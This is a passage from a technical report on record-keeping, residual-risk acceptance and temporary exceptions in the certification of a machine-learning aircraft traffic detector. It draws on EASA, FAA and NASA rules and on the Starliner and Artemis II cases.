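Nimrod is a stronger argument against records that nobody checks than against records in general, and working without formal records causes problems too. The FAA says it introduced issue papers because staff had handled certification questions verbally and by letter, and many unresolved questions came to light only late in a programme. It gives no figures, but the account is plausible, since two people can leave a meeting with different ideas of what they agreed.

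Opening the record before the decision and dating each stage makes it harder to invent the reasoning afterwards. An FAA issue paper can begin with only a statement of the problem and its background, and staff may write the conclusion only after the applicant has had a chance to comment on the FAA's full position. For TD-2.3, the developer could enter the 1.5% limit and the version of the test set before running the test, so that nobody could adjust the limit to fit the result.

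Haddon-Cave proposed that the responsible people write the documents themselves and keep them shorter. He also proposed renaming the "safety case" a "risk case", to discourage people from assuming that the answer is already known. Software can help with length by automatically filling in hashes, part numbers and data versions. The signatory would still have to write the reasons, the assumptions and the response to any dissent, because these show whether anyone thought about the decision.

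Auditors can also check what records contain rather than whether they exist. The FAA warns its engineers that a quality-assurance record may show only that a review took place. In that case, the engineers should examine a sample of the planning documents and compare their findings with the record's conclusion. FAA engineers also typically choose to watch the developer regenerate the software from its archive. An auditor of TD-2.3 could ask the developer to repeat the main test using only the items listed in DR-0147.

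Sampling can miss errors in a small fleet. If the installation records for 4 of the 40 aircraft were wrong, an auditor who checked 10 at random would have about a 70% chance of finding at least one error. Checking all 40 would take longer but would find every error, and a maintenance team could do it by reading the software version from each unit at the aircraft's next scheduled inspection.

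## How long must the records be kept, and in what form?

An auditor can repeat the main test behind DR-0147 only if the developer still has everything the record refers to. For aircraft with 20 years of service ahead of them, the developer might need to retrieve in 2046 images and software that date from 2026.

### Retention periods

The European retention periods come from EASA's *21.A.1 Scope*, which contains Part 21's record-keeping rule, point 21.A.5. The rule requires companies to maintain their design information but sets no retention period. EASA gives the periods in its acceptable means of compliance and guidance, so a company could propose another arrangement but would have to justify it.

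The US periods are binding and come from *Part 5—Safety Management Systems* and *§ 450.219 Records* in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations. The NASA rows follow NASA's *NRRS 1441.1* (2024) and apply to programmes that are first of a kind, set precedents or attract wide attention. An early mission with a flight-critical trained model would probably qualify. The last row uses the 2012 wording of the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E*, which binds a contractor through the contract.

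| Record | Holder | Period | Starting event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part 21: design data and proof of compliance | Holder of the design approval | Operational life of the product, part or appliance | Creation or last amendment of the record |
| Part 21: production data showing conformity | Production organisation | At least 3 years | Issue of the conformity statement or release certificate |
| Part 5: results of safety risk management | Airline or aircraft manufacturer | As long as the risk control remains relevant | None stated |
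| Part 5: results of safety assurance, such as monitoring and audits | Airline or aircraft manufacturer | At least 5 years | None stated |
| Part 450: proof that a launch or re-entry followed the licence | Licensee | 3 years | None stated |
| Part 450: records of a serious mishap | Licensee | Until any federal investigation ends and the FAA releases the records | The mishap |
| NASA: waivers, safety analysis reports, verification of flight software | Office of record | Destruction after 0 to 30 years | Close of the programme, or end of a five-year block |
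| NASA: routine project records | Office of record | Destruction at 0 to 15 years old, and no later than 5 years after the programme ends | Creation of the record |
| MIL-STD-882E: configuration and documents behind a risk acceptance | Government | Life of the system | None stated |

For TD-2.3, the "operational life" ends only when the last detector leaves service, including any spare that a mechanic could still install. EASA's list of design data includes test reports, special conditions and Certification Review Items, but not training images. The developer should probably keep the images for the same period anyway, because they are part of its case that the detector works and objective CM-01 already requires it to archive them.

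Part 5 covers airlines, some smaller operators, and manufacturers that hold both a type certificate and a production certificate for the same product. It does not cover companies that hold only a supplemental type certificate. If TD-2.3's operator were a US airline, it would have to keep its analysis of the low-sun weakness for as long as it relied on crew training to control that risk. It could discard its quarterly counts of low-sun encounters after five years, so an investigator in 2035 might find the reasoning from 2026 but not the counts used to test it.

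The FAA (2026) moved all US launch and re-entry licensing under Part 450 in March. The three-year retention period has no stated start, so a cautious licensee would count from the end of the flight. The rule covers only launch and re-entry, so it would apply to a model that steers a returning capsule but not to one that sorts images in orbit.

Under NASA's retention periods, an approval could outlast its evidence. NASA's *Program and Project Records* (2004) proposed keeping some project records permanently and others for shorter periods. The agency now counts approvals, hazard analyses and flight readiness reviews among the records essential to a programme's history, but staff may destroy waivers and software verification records at any time from 0 to 30 years after the programme closes. To keep an approval checkable, a project should retain both for close to 30 years after closure. According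 to the next edition, NASA (2025), the schedules also cover records that contractors hold.

### The AI Act's ten years

Article 18 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep its technical documentation, quality-management documents and declaration of conformity for ten years after placing the system on the market or putting it into service. The system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime (Article 12), and providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months (Article 19).

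Neither Article 12 nor Article 18 binds an airborne component directly. Article 2(2) exempts products covered by the sector laws in Annex I, Section B from most of the Act's duties. That list includes the EU's basic aviation law only for unmanned aircraft, so the Act's high-risk rules have even less bearing on equipment for a crewed aircraft, such as TD-2.3. The Act also excludes systems used only for military purposes.

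Article 12 could still affect aircraft through Article 108, because it is in the section on high-risk requirements. EASA may therefore have to write a logging requirement for aircraft. It has no similar reason to copy the ten-year period in Article 18, which is in the next section, on the duties of providers.

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal behind the 2025–2026 amendments, offered simpler technical documentation to more companies and described no change to Articles 12 or 18. The later agreement to postpone the high-risk rules delays both articles.

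Ten years would in any case be too short for most aircraft. If the developer put TD-2.3 on the market in 2026, the Article 18 period would end in 2036, but the aircraft might fly for another decade. The ten-year rule would require longer retention only if the operator withdrew the detector early.

### Repeating a test or repeating the training

To repeat the main test of TD-2.3, engineers need the stored model, the software around it, the test images with their labels, and a working detector unit. The model is frozen, so the same image should produce the same score if the software calculates in a fixed order. Engineers can then compare the old and new results for each encounter.

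Reproducing the training exactly is much harder. A training program uses random numbers to set the initial parameters, shuffle the images and often crop or brighten them. It generates these numbers from a starting number called the seed. To produce the same model again, engineers need the same seed, images, labels and settings, and the same versions of the training framework, its mathematics libraries and the hardware drivers.

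Even this may not be enough. A graphics processor can add the same numbers in a different order on each run, which changes the rounding. According to the documentation of PyTorch, a widely used training framework, results may differ between releases and types of hardware even with identical seeds.

Training can magnify these differences because each step starts from the result of the one before. If a difference of one part in ten million grew by 0.1% per step, it would be as large as the parameter itself after about 16,000 steps, and training a large network can take hundreds of thousands of steps. Developers can choose settings that fix the order of calculation, but these usually slow training and must be chosen before the original run.

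Few decisions depend on exact reproduction:

| Decision | Work required |
|---|---|
| Does the evidence for an old approval hold up? | Repeat the test on the stored model |
| Would TD-2.3 miss this particular glider again? | Run the stored model on images from that flight |
| Can the model move to a new onboard processor? | Convert the stored model and repeat the test |
| Did a batch of wrong labels cause the misses? | Retrain several times with the batch and several times without it |
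| Did the approved parameters really come from the listed data? | Reproduce the training run exactly |

A single retraining can mislead when the question is whether wrong labels caused a failure. Suppose the developer retrains once without the bad batch, and the new model detects the glider. Changing only the random seed might have had the same effect. If nine of ten models trained without the batch detect the glider, but only two of ten trained with it do, the wrong labels probably caused the failure.

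Exact reproduction is most useful when someone suspects tampering. An insider could alter the parameter file before approval so that the detector ignores one kind of aircraft while its average miss rate stays at 1%. Retraining the model and getting a similar average would not expose the change. But if an exact rerun produced a file with the approved hash, that would be very strong evidence that the parameters came from the listed data and code.

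By 2046 the detector's processor may be out of production. The developer could store working units, or build an emulator and check it against the original hardware while that still runs. The developer should also save the model's score for every test encounter, so that engineers with replacement hardware could find which scores differ. At 4 bytes each, 10,000 scores take only 40 kilobytes.

EASA accepts any storage medium that lasts for the required period and keeps the records readable. A parameter file that opens only in a program whose licence has expired would fail the readability condition, so the developer should also save the parameters in a documented, open format.

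### Large data sets

Ten million training images of 5 megabytes each need 50 terabytes. If the set grows by 10 terabytes a year and the developer saves a full copy of each yearly version, 20 versions will need 2,900 terabytes. Storing each image once, with a list of the images in each version, reduces this to 240 terabytes. If the list identifies each image by a 32-byte hash, a list of ten million images takes only 320 megabytes.

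Lossy compression would save more space, but it changes the pixels, so the stored images would no longer be the ones the developer used. If the developer has to save storage space, it should protect the test set first, although losing the training set would still prevent it from retraining the model or investigating the labels.

### Supplier secrecy

A company that labels images or supplies a partly trained model may refuse to hand over its data. Under EASA's guidance, an approved design organisation must ensure that its suppliers' record systems are as dependable as its own. It must also specify who keeps each record and how it will supervise their systems.

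Approval holders must arrange for the authority to see the documents, records and data of their partners, suppliers and subcontractors. A supplier could therefore keep its images from the developer, but the contract should still let the regulator see them. The wording of this requirement appears in EASA's *Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-02(C)* (2025), which would also extend the record-keeping rule to certified drones and their control units.

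The US military has a stronger position on hazard records. Under MIL-STD-882E, the contractor and the government both have access to the hazard tracking system, and the government receives "government purpose rights" in its contents. These rights also cover studies, analyses and test data that the contractor generates for the system under the contract. They probably do not cover training images that the contractor collected earlier for its own purposes, so the programme should negotiate access to those images separately.

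Escrow is a possible compromise. The supplier deposits its data with a third party, which releases it only under agreed conditions, such as the supplier closing down. An independent auditor should inspect the deposit at the start, because a hash cannot show that the supplier deposited the right files.

When a developer adapts a public model, it may be unable to obtain that model's original training data. It can then reproduce only its own part of the training, starting from a stored copy of the public model.

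### Personal data

Training images for a traffic detector may show people near a runway, or registration marks that can be traced to an aircraft's owner. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to have their data erased in some circumstances, with an exception where EU or national law requires the holder to process the data. Point 21.A.5 imposes such a requirement for design information in general but does not mention training images, so a developer could not be sure the exception covers a particular photograph.

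The simplest solution is to blur faces and registration marks before freezing the data sets, then train and test on the blurred images. If the developer has to delete test images later, it should issue a new version of the set, record the reason and recalculate the miss rate, as it would after correcting labels. Deleting images from the training set would leave the approved model unchanged, but nobody could then reproduce its training exactly.

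Companies may also delete staff records that an investigator would want. EASA asks design organisations to keep the authorisation records of certain staff, including those who independently verify compliance, for at least three years after they leave, change position or stop being authorised, whichever comes first. By 2046 the company may have no proof that the engineer who checked TD-2.3's evidence was authorised to do so. It can avoid this by copying the authorisation's number, scope and dates into the decision record.

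### Companies that close or sell a design

When a company transfers a certificate, EASA expects the related records to go to the new holder. The buyer should check every file against the hashes in the approved index and repeat the main test before completing the purchase, while the seller's engineers are still available to explain any differences.

The danger is greater if the company closes without a buyer, because a storage provider may delete the data once the bills go unpaid, while 40 aircraft still carry the detector. Escrow with prepaid storage would protect the data. The operator could also keep its own copy of the installed package and the configuration index. These would let it identify and reload TD-2.3, but not correct a fault in the model.

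### Showing that a record is unaltered

EASA requires companies to control access to their records and protect them against alteration and tampering. Its guidance describes a scanned PDF as "not modifiable", but many programs can edit a PDF. A hash is better evidence that a file hasn't changed, provided that nobody can replace both the file and the hash.

A digital signature makes such a replacement detectable. The signatory's software computes the record's hash and signs it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If DR-0147 lists the hashes of its supporting documents, one signature protects them all. Suppose someone edits test report TR-88 to show 80 misses instead of 100. The report would no longer match the hash in DR-0147, and updating that hash to match would invalidate the signature unless the person had the signatory's secret key and could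 sign the record again.

The signatory could still rewrite the record later and sign it again with an old date. An outside time-stamping service makes this harder by signing the record's hash together with the current time.

To protect the archive itself, engineers should be able to add revisions but not overwrite or delete existing ones, and the archive's administrators should not have the signatories' keys. If each record also contains the hash of the previous one, checking the hashes will reveal whether a record has been removed from the middle. This check won't detect removal of the newest record, so the developer should regularly send the latest hash to someone outside the company, such as the regulator.

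Over 20 or 30 years, the algorithms may weaken too. In 2017, researchers produced two different files with the same hash under SHA-1, once a standard algorithm. Archivists should therefore add a new time stamp with a stronger algorithm before the old time stamp becomes unreliable.

Hashes can reveal damage to a file but cannot repair it, so the archive also needs several copies. If each copy has a 1% chance of loss or damage in any year, a single copy has a 74% chance of surviving 30 years. With three independent copies, checked every year and replaced when damaged, the chance of losing all three in the same year is one in a million, or about 30 in a million over the 30 years. The copies are independent only if they are at different sites and no single administrator can delete them all.

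## How is residual risk accepted and documented?

The archive also has to preserve the record in which someone agreed to operate with the residual risk. Accepting that risk properly takes six steps:

1. State the hazard as a chain of events. For example, the detector misses a glider in low sun, the crew does not see it either, and the two aircraft collide.
2. Apply practical measures, such as more low-sun training images or a briefing for crews.
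3. Estimate how likely and how severe the remaining risk is.
4. State how uncertain the estimate is, and why.
5. Obtain acceptance from someone with the authority to give it.
6. Set the conditions under which someone must review the decision.

### Fixed objectives or a named official

Civil regulators decide in advance how much risk is acceptable. For large aeroplanes, a major failure condition may occur on average no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours, a hazardous one once in 10 million and a catastrophic one once in a billion. The applicant shows that the design meets these limits, and the authority certifies that it does. Nobody has to sign a statement that a given number of accidents is tolerable. In Issue 02, EASA applies the same principle to machine learning, which should bring no more risk than an equivalent traditional system.

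In the US military and at NASA, an official accepts a stated risk. NASA's *Agency Risk Management Procedural Requirements* (NPR 8000.4C, 2022) makes one manager, rather than a committee, answerable for each acceptance. Independent technical authorities must agree that the technical case is sound, the manager has the authority to accept the risk, and the risk is acceptable. If they disagree, the decision goes up one level as a formal dissent. If they agree, the manager still reports the acceptance one level up.

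| | Civil certification | US military | NASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on risk | Fixed by the regulator for each severity | No fixed ceiling; higher risks need a more senior signature | Acceptance criteria in the project's risk plan |
| Meaning of the signature | The design meets the requirements | The official accepts this risk | The manager accepts this risk, for stated reasons |
| Consent on behalf of those exposed | None | User representative, for serious and high risks | Spokesperson and supervisors of the crew |
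| Place of the record | Compliance documents and certificate | Hazard tracking system | Risk database or another controlled system |

The military entry for the record is based on AcqNotes, a guide to US defence procurement. At NASA, the Administrator consents to the risk on behalf of the general public.

To accept a risk, NASA requires a signed form that gives or cites the technical case, the assumptions, the acceptance criteria and an evaluation of the combined risk. The combined risk matters because small risks add up. If managers accept 20 independent risks, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing the spacecraft, the total chance of losing it is about 2%. The project must also set an interval for reviewing the assumptions. Accepting a safety risk depends partly on a finding that the project has done everything practical to remove or reduce it.

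The directive also covers decisions that managers may not think of as accepting risk, such as granting a waiver, cancelling a promised test or going ahead after a flight readiness review. If the team behind a lunar lander's image classifier dropped its tests on images with long shadows to save a month, the manager would have to justify and sign for the added risk. When NASA takes delivery of a spacecraft, it also becomes responsible for the risks the contractor accepted.

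Fixed limits suit airliners because passengers cannot judge the risk and fleets are large enough to make average rates meaningful. They suit a first lunar landing less well, because there is no fleet and the agency may reasonably accept more risk for a larger gain. A named official can weigh that risk against the gain and explain the decision to an investigator later, but may also be under pressure to launch.

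### Known defects at approval

Civil approvals still involve judgements about individual risks, most visibly when software has known faults. EASA's *AMC 20-189 The Management of Open Problem Reports (OPRs)* (2020) covers airborne electronics that could contribute to a failure condition classed as major or worse, which would include a level C detector. A problem report is "open" if the developer has not closed it by the time of approval. The FAA's *Management of Open Problem Reports (OPRs)* (2022) gives very similar guidance. Both documents are voluntary, and neither mentions machine learning.

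The applicant puts each open report into one class. If several apply, the highest in the table takes priority. The examples are invented.

| Class | Meaning | Example for TD-2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | Could lead to a major, hazardous or catastrophic failure condition, or affect compliance with operating rules | High miss rate in low sun |
| Functional | Affects a function, with less serious consequences | Display sometimes shows a distant balloon twice |
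| Process | Departure from a plan or standard that cannot affect safety or function | Late signature on a completed review |
| Life-cycle data | Deficiency in a document or other data, with no fault in the process | Typing error in a test report |

Equipment makers often do not know how an aircraft manufacturer will use their product. If a problem report could be functional in one installation and significant in another, EASA expects them to classify it as significant. They may take account of a safeguard that another company controls only if they have validated it with that company. For example, the developer of TD-2.3 could not use crew training as a reason to downgrade the low-sun weakness unless the operator had confirmed the training.

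The applicant then assesses each report for operating restrictions and links to other reports. For significant and functional reports, it must also determine the underlying technical cause. A significant report without enough mitigation or justification should be resolved before approval. The rest can stay open, but the applicant has to disclose them in a summary that the affected companies can understand. The entry for the low-sun weakness might look like this:

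| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | PR-212 |
| Affected item | TD-2.3 parameter file, in software TD-SW-230 |
| Problem | The detector misses more aircraft when the camera faces a low sun: 55 in 1,000 encounters, against 45 in 9,000 in good light |
| Conditions | Sun in the camera's view and less than 10° above the horizon |
| Class | Significant |
| Related reports | PR-187, false alerts from lens glare |
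| Technical cause | Probably too few low-sun images in training set TRN-14; retraining tests not complete |
| Mitigation | Crew training, confirmed by the operator; continued lookout |
| Restriction | Crews must not treat an empty display as evidence of clear airspace |

Recording this weakness as a problem report seems better than leaving it out, because the misses cluster in conditions that a crew can recognise and prepare for. A developer could object that it is not a defect, since TD-2.3 meets its overall limit of 1.5% and the software runs as its engineers intended. EASA's definition of a problem report includes "anomalous behaviour" but leaves unclear whether a statistical weakness qualifies. Scattered misses with no common pattern fit better in the performance figures, since a hundred separate reports would make the important one hard to find.

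As with the mislabelled images described earlier, the developer can confirm the technical cause only by retraining several times, here with more low-sun images. Until then, the entry should list the cause as probable.

Under EASA's guidance, an incompletely verified requirement should not go into the process class, because nobody yet knows its effect on safety. If TD-2.3's test set contained no gliders at dusk, the developer should therefore report the gap as significant or functional, even if the only known mistake was in planning the tests.

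### From test errors to a failure probability

Like the US military, civil regulators do not normally expect a failure rate for software and rely on disciplined development instead. For a trained model, however, EASA's proposed means of compliance for the safety assessment (MOC-SA-01) calls for a conservative estimate of how often each kind of failure will occur, based on measured performance, whenever the assessment must be quantitative.

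The developer first lists the ways the component can fail. TD-2.3 can miss an aircraft, report one that is not there or show one in the wrong place. The developer then chooses a measure that reflects the hazard. The share of encounters missed is more useful than the share of images missed, because a detector that overlooks an aircraft in one image may find it in the next.

The error in operation is then at most the error in development plus the generalisation gap. The classical bound given earlier would allow a gap of 55 percentage points, which is too large to support any useful claim. EASA's remedy then is to constrain the training further or change the system's design. EASA also accepts estimates of the gap from evaluation data. For TD-2.3, the developer should carry forward the upper end of the 95% interval, about 1.2%, instead of the measured 1%.

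If an aircraft has one encounter every ten flight hours and the detector misses 1.2% of them, it misses about one every 830 flight hours. Suppose the safety assessment allows at most one encounter per 100,000 flight hours that nobody notices in time. The crew, controllers and other equipment would then have to catch all but about 1 in 120 of the detector's misses.

EASA cautions that these errors are "quantities on average", which matters when several safeguards fail in the same conditions. Suppose the other safeguards overlook 1 in 1,000 aircraft in good light but 1 in 50 in low sun, when the crew is squinting too. Their average failure rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.29%. Multiplying the averages gives 0.1 × 1% × 0.29%, or one unnoticed encounter in about 345,000 flight hours, comfortably within the limit. Calculating each condition separately gives

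0.1 × (0.9 × 0.5% × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5.5% × 2%) ≈ 0.0000115 per hour,

or one in about 87,000 hours, which is over the limit. EASA asks applicants to look for the parts of the operational design domain where errors are high, and to check that supposedly independent items have uncorrelated errors.

EASA also distinguishes two sources of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, such as too few pictures of gliders, and more data can reduce it. Aleatory uncertainty comes from randomness, such as sensor noise. Some of it will always remain, and the applicant has to assess its effect on the whole system. In a footnote, EASA acknowledges that connecting machine-learning probabilities with safety analysis is still difficult and needs further study.

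### How much failure-free flying is enough?

Engineers could instead try to demonstrate a low failure rate directly. If the probability of failure in one trial is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

Showing a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 flight hours therefore takes about 300,000 hours without a failure. The 40 aircraft with TD-2.3 fly 120,000 hours a year, so they would need 2.5 years. One failure would raise the requirement to about 474,000 hours, or nearly four years. The fleet would need 250 failure-free years to show that it meets the limit for hazardous conditions, and 25,000 years for catastrophic conditions.

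Even a satisfactory system can fail such a test. If its true failure rate were 1 in 200,000 hours, half the limit, it would have only a 22% chance of completing 300,000 hours without a failure. The hours also have to come from one version, or from versions the developer can show to be equivalent, so yearly retraining could restart the count before the test finished.

The failures must also be visible. If the detector misses a passing glider and the crew doesn't see it either, nobody files a report and the flight appears free of failures. The operator would need an independent record, such as radar data, to discover the failure, but radar may also miss a small glider.

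Test images accumulate much faster than flight hours, but they are rarely independent trials. A camera that records an approaching aircraft for ten seconds at ten images a second produces 100 nearly identical pictures. If the model misses the aircraft in one of them, it will probably miss it in the next. A common approximation for the effective number of trials is

*n*ₑ = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

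where *m* is the number of images per encounter and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. For 10,000 images from 100 encounters with a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is only 198. If the model made no errors on them, the upper bound would be about 1.5%, compared with 0.03% for 10,000 independent images.

Counting whole encounters removes this problem, but encounters at the same airport still share backgrounds, weather and often local aircraft. The dissenting engineer in DR-0147 objected partly because the low-sun data came from two airports. The 3,000 extra encounters that record requires would help much less if they came from the same two airports, so the condition should also specify new locations.

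### When explanation and learning assurance are incomplete

Section C.5 of EASA's Issue 02, "safety risk mitigation", covers extra safeguards for models that fall short on explainability or learning assurance. Under objective SRM-01, the applicant decides whether it has met the explainability and learning assurance objectives well enough or needs further protection. Under SRM-02, it puts any protection needed in place. Extra protection is more likely to be needed when the AI has more authority or the function is more critical. The applicant also considers relevant service experience when deciding.

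EASA mainly suggests a run-time monitor with a conventional backup. This suits TD-2.3 poorly because the monitor would need another way to detect a missed glider. EASA also suggests a switch that lets the user turn the function off to avoid being distracted by wrong outputs. For TD-2.3, a switch would help with false alerts but not with missed aircraft, because the crew would have no reason to use it when an aircraft is missed.

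These safeguards may compensate only for gaps in explainability and learning assurance. They may not replace any part of what EASA calls trustworthiness analysis, which consists of the description of the application, the safety assessment, the information security work and the ethics assessment. For example, an applicant that had installed a backup would still have to analyse tampering with training images. The safety assessment must also cover the safeguard, including any requirement that it be independent of the model.

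EASA gives no numerical threshold for sufficient coverage. This accommodates very different applications, but it could also lead an applicant and the agency to disagree late in a project about how much protection is enough. They should settle this in the certification plan, before the applicant has built a system with no room for a backup.

### Starliner's crewed test

Before Boeing's Starliner spacecraft carried two astronauts to the International Space Station in June 2024, engineers found a small helium leak in its propulsion system. NASA and Boeing analysed the leak, concluded that the spacecraft could tolerate a much larger one, and cleared the flight at an additional readiness review. During the approach to the station, more leaks appeared and five of the 28 small manoeuvring thrusters stopped working, although four later recovered. NASA brought the spacecraft back without the astronauts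 in September.

The leak had gone through an explicit review, but the thruster risk was accepted on weaker grounds. Thrusters had also failed on earlier Starliner flights. According to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026), the inquiries into those failures had ended before finding the cause or had accepted an unexplained anomaly. Without knowing the cause, engineers had little basis for estimating how many thrusters might fail together on the next flight. NPR 8000.4C, in force since 2022, requires managers to justify such implicit acceptances of risk in the same way as explicit ones.

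An independent team began investigating the Starliner mission in February 2025 and finished its report that November. The report, which NASA released in February 2026, listed hardware failures, qualification gaps, leadership mistakes and cultural breakdowns that together had created risks inconsistent with the agency's standards for human spaceflight. Administrator Jared Isaacman said the wish to have two companies able to carry astronauts had influenced engineering and operational decisions, especially during and immediately after the mission. He also stressed that NASA had accepted Starliner, although Boeing had built it.

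Isaacman was criticising decisions made before he took office, but NASA had commissioned the investigation before his appointment. Wattles also reports in *NASA designates botched Boeing Starliner test flight a ‘Type A mishap’* that the investigators found critical weaknesses in NASA's oversight model.

NASA retroactively classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, about 20 months after launch because of the lost manoeuvrability and the financial damage (NASASpaceflight, 2026). Until then, a search of the agency's records for Type A mishaps would not have found this flight, on which a crewed spacecraft temporarily lost control near the station.

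### The Artemis II heat shield

NASA had more time to decide about the heat shield for Artemis II, its first crewed flight around the Moon since the Apollo programme. When the uncrewed Artemis I capsule returned in December 2022, charred material had broken away from its heat shield in more than 100 places. Cabin temperatures had stayed within limits, so a crew would have survived, but engineers had not predicted the damage.

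In December 2024, NASA announced that the cause was gas building up inside the heat shield's outer material faster than it could escape, until the pressure cracked the material. Earlier ground tests had used higher heating rates, which made the charred layer more porous and let the gas out. These apparently harsher tests therefore did not reveal a failure that occurred under milder heating. The developer of TD-2.3 could make a similar mistake by testing in thick haze and assuming that clear air with a low sun would be easier.

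NASA decided to keep the Artemis II capsule's existing heat shield and change the capsule's path through the atmosphere to reduce the conditions that had caused the cracking. An independent review team agreed with NASA about the cause. NASA published a summary of its reasoning but not the full technical reports at the time, so outside engineers had difficulty checking how much margin remained.

Specialists still disagreed shortly before the flight. Danny Olivas, a former astronaut who had served on the review team, told CNN in January 2026 that the heat shield was not the one NASA would want to give its astronauts, but he believed the agency understood the problem. Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat-shield expert, thought NASA did not understand the problem well enough to fly a crew.

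Artemis II flew around the Moon in April 2026, and its four astronauts returned safely. One success provides very little statistical evidence, since the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure probability after one successful trial is still 95%. Engineers can learn more by measuring how much material the recovered heat shield lost and comparing it with their prediction.

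## How should a temporary exception expire?

A temporary exception allows a departure from a requirement for a limited time or amount of flying, whereas a permanent risk acceptance stands until someone reopens it. NASA set a similar limit when it accepted the Artemis II heat shield for one capsule and planned a more permeable version for later ones.

TD-2.3 could need an exception if, after the approval in DR-0147, the developer found a fault in the camera's exposure control. Suppose the tests did not show the fault because the images came from pre-production cameras, and the detector now misses 25.5% of encounters in low sun instead of 5.5%. If 10% of encounters are in low sun, the average miss rate rises from 1% to 3%, twice the 1.5% limit. The fix will take months to test and approve, and the operator wants to keep using the detector in the meantime.

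### Who grants an exception

Space agencies define "deviation" and "waiver" differently. Under NASA's *NID 7120.148*, the December 2024 text of the agency's project management rules, a request for relief from a requirement is a deviation if it comes before the requirement is under configuration control and a waiver if it comes afterwards. Under ECSS's *Configuration and information management*, a planned departure leads to a request for deviation and an unplanned one to a request for waiver. If a lander project has already baselined the accuracy its image classifier must reach, and its engineers then foresee that the model will fall short, NASA would treat their request as a waiver, while a European customer would treat it as a deviation.

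At NASA, the organisation that set a requirement decides on a request for relief from it, unless it has delegated that authority. It consults the other organisations that helped set the requirement, and the project informs the next level of management. The request must include the reasons and a risk evaluation, but the rules on relief do not require an end date. According to NASA's software handbook, a software waiver may need approval from both the engineering and safety authorities.

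NASA-STD 8709.20, NASA's standard on relief from safety requirements, comes closer to an expiry rule. Its request form has a "Duration" field, with examples such as "until launch" and "until June 2012". Where relief increases the risk, a plan must also give dates or milestones for returning to compliance or reducing the risk. In an emergency, or when urgent work arises outside normal hours, the senior safety official and the senior manager at the worksite can approve a "real-time" waiver for a specific period. The officials who would normally decide must review it at the earliest opportunity.

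| Form | Who grants it | When it ends | Automatic end |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA deviation or waiver | Organisation that set the requirement | No end date required | No |
| NASA safety waiver | Safety chief or delegate; a manager accepts the risk | Date or event in the "Duration" field | If the field gives one |
| NASA real-time safety waiver | Safety official and manager at the worksite | End of the stated period | Yes |
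| ECSS deviation or waiver | Customer | Terms of the approved request | Depends on the terms |
| FAA exemption | FAA, on petition | Date in the grant, if there is one | Not always |
| EU permit to fly | Country of registration | After 12 months at most, for most purposes | Yes |
| Minimum-equipment-list interval | Operator, under a list the authority approves | Usually after 3, 10 or 120 days | Yes |
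| Compliance time in an airworthiness directive | EASA or the FAA | Deadline in the directive | Yes |
| US Navy interim flight clearance | Naval Air Systems Command | Date or event in the clearance | Yes |

A permit to fly lets an aircraft without a valid certificate of airworthiness make certain flights, such as a test flight or a trip to a repair base. Under EASA's *Easy Access Rules for Airworthiness and Environmental Certification (Regulation (EU) No 748/2012)* (2022), the country of registration is the authority for the permit, but EASA approves the flight conditions that concern the safety of the design. The US Navy similarly uses an interim flight clearance for a configuration or type of flying that the aircraft's permanent manuals do not cover.

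A minimum equipment list names the equipment that may be out of order when an aircraft departs. *EASA Regulatory Drivers for Reliability & Defect Control*, a summary by the training company Sofema Online, explains that operators must repair defects affecting safe operation within the limits set by this list or the maintenance data. They can postpone a repair only under a procedure that the authority has approved. This arrangement suits a detector that has stopped working, but the faulty TD-2.3 still displays traffic, so a crew would have no reason to report it as out of order, and the repair period would never start.

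FAA exemptions for airline operations usually have an end date, while an exemption from a design standard can last as long as the design. In late 2023 Boeing petitioned for a temporary design exemption for the 737 MAX 7, whose engine anti-ice system could overheat part of the engine housing in dry air. The exemption would have lasted until the end of May 2026, and pilots would have had to switch the system off in time to prevent overheating until Boeing had a permanent solution. The end date did not address critics' main objection that safety would depend on pilots remembering to do this. Boeing withdrew the petition in January 2024 after opposition in Congress.

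### Dates, flight hours and baselines

An exception can end in several ways:

- A calendar date is easy to check, but busy aircraft accumulate more risk before it arrives.
- A limit in flight hours follows exposure closely, but someone has to track the hours for each aircraft.
- A number of flights suits a risk that arises mainly at take-off or landing, or a trip to a repair base. The A320 directive of November 2025, for example, allowed up to three flights without passengers.
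- A mission phase suits a spacecraft. A waiver for an image classifier might apply during the cruise to the Moon and end before the landing.
- The next baseline ends an exception when the design or the requirement changes, so that it cannot carry over to a version that nobody assessed.

Expiry triggered by a change already exists in both aviation and space. In a document on delegated authority, NASA requires a project to get approval again for any relief affected by a change to the approved project plan. In Europe, EASA can approve an alternative way of dealing with the unsafe condition in an airworthiness directive. According to EASA's *Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-02(D)* (2025), such an approval would remain valid if EASA revised the directive but lapse if a new directive superseded it.

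Exceptions for whole fleets also need care because of baselines. NASA's safety standard allows a "fleet" waiver for many items of essentially the same configuration, such as every Delta II rocket of one model. NASA's software handbook recommends stating the scope of generic waivers in well-understood terms. For a trained model, "the same configuration" should mean the same baseline.

An exception should combine several limits and end at whichever comes first. The one for TD-2.3 could end after 750 flight hours on each aircraft, after three months, or on approval of a corrected version. An aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year would reach the first two limits together. One that flies 4,500 hours a year would reach 750 hours after two months. If its exception ran for the full three months instead, it would fly 1,125 hours with the fault, 50% more than intended. The three-month limit matters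 for an aircraft that hardly flies, because the traffic and the weather may change before it reaches 750 hours.

### Deriving the limit from risk

The figure of 750 hours comes from guidance on correcting defects that EASA publishes with Part 21. When EASA finds an unsafe condition that probably affects other aircraft too, it must issue an airworthiness directive with a compliance time. Until that deadline, operators may fly with a known defect, so the compliance time is in effect a temporary exception. EASA's method sets a maximum for it in four steps:

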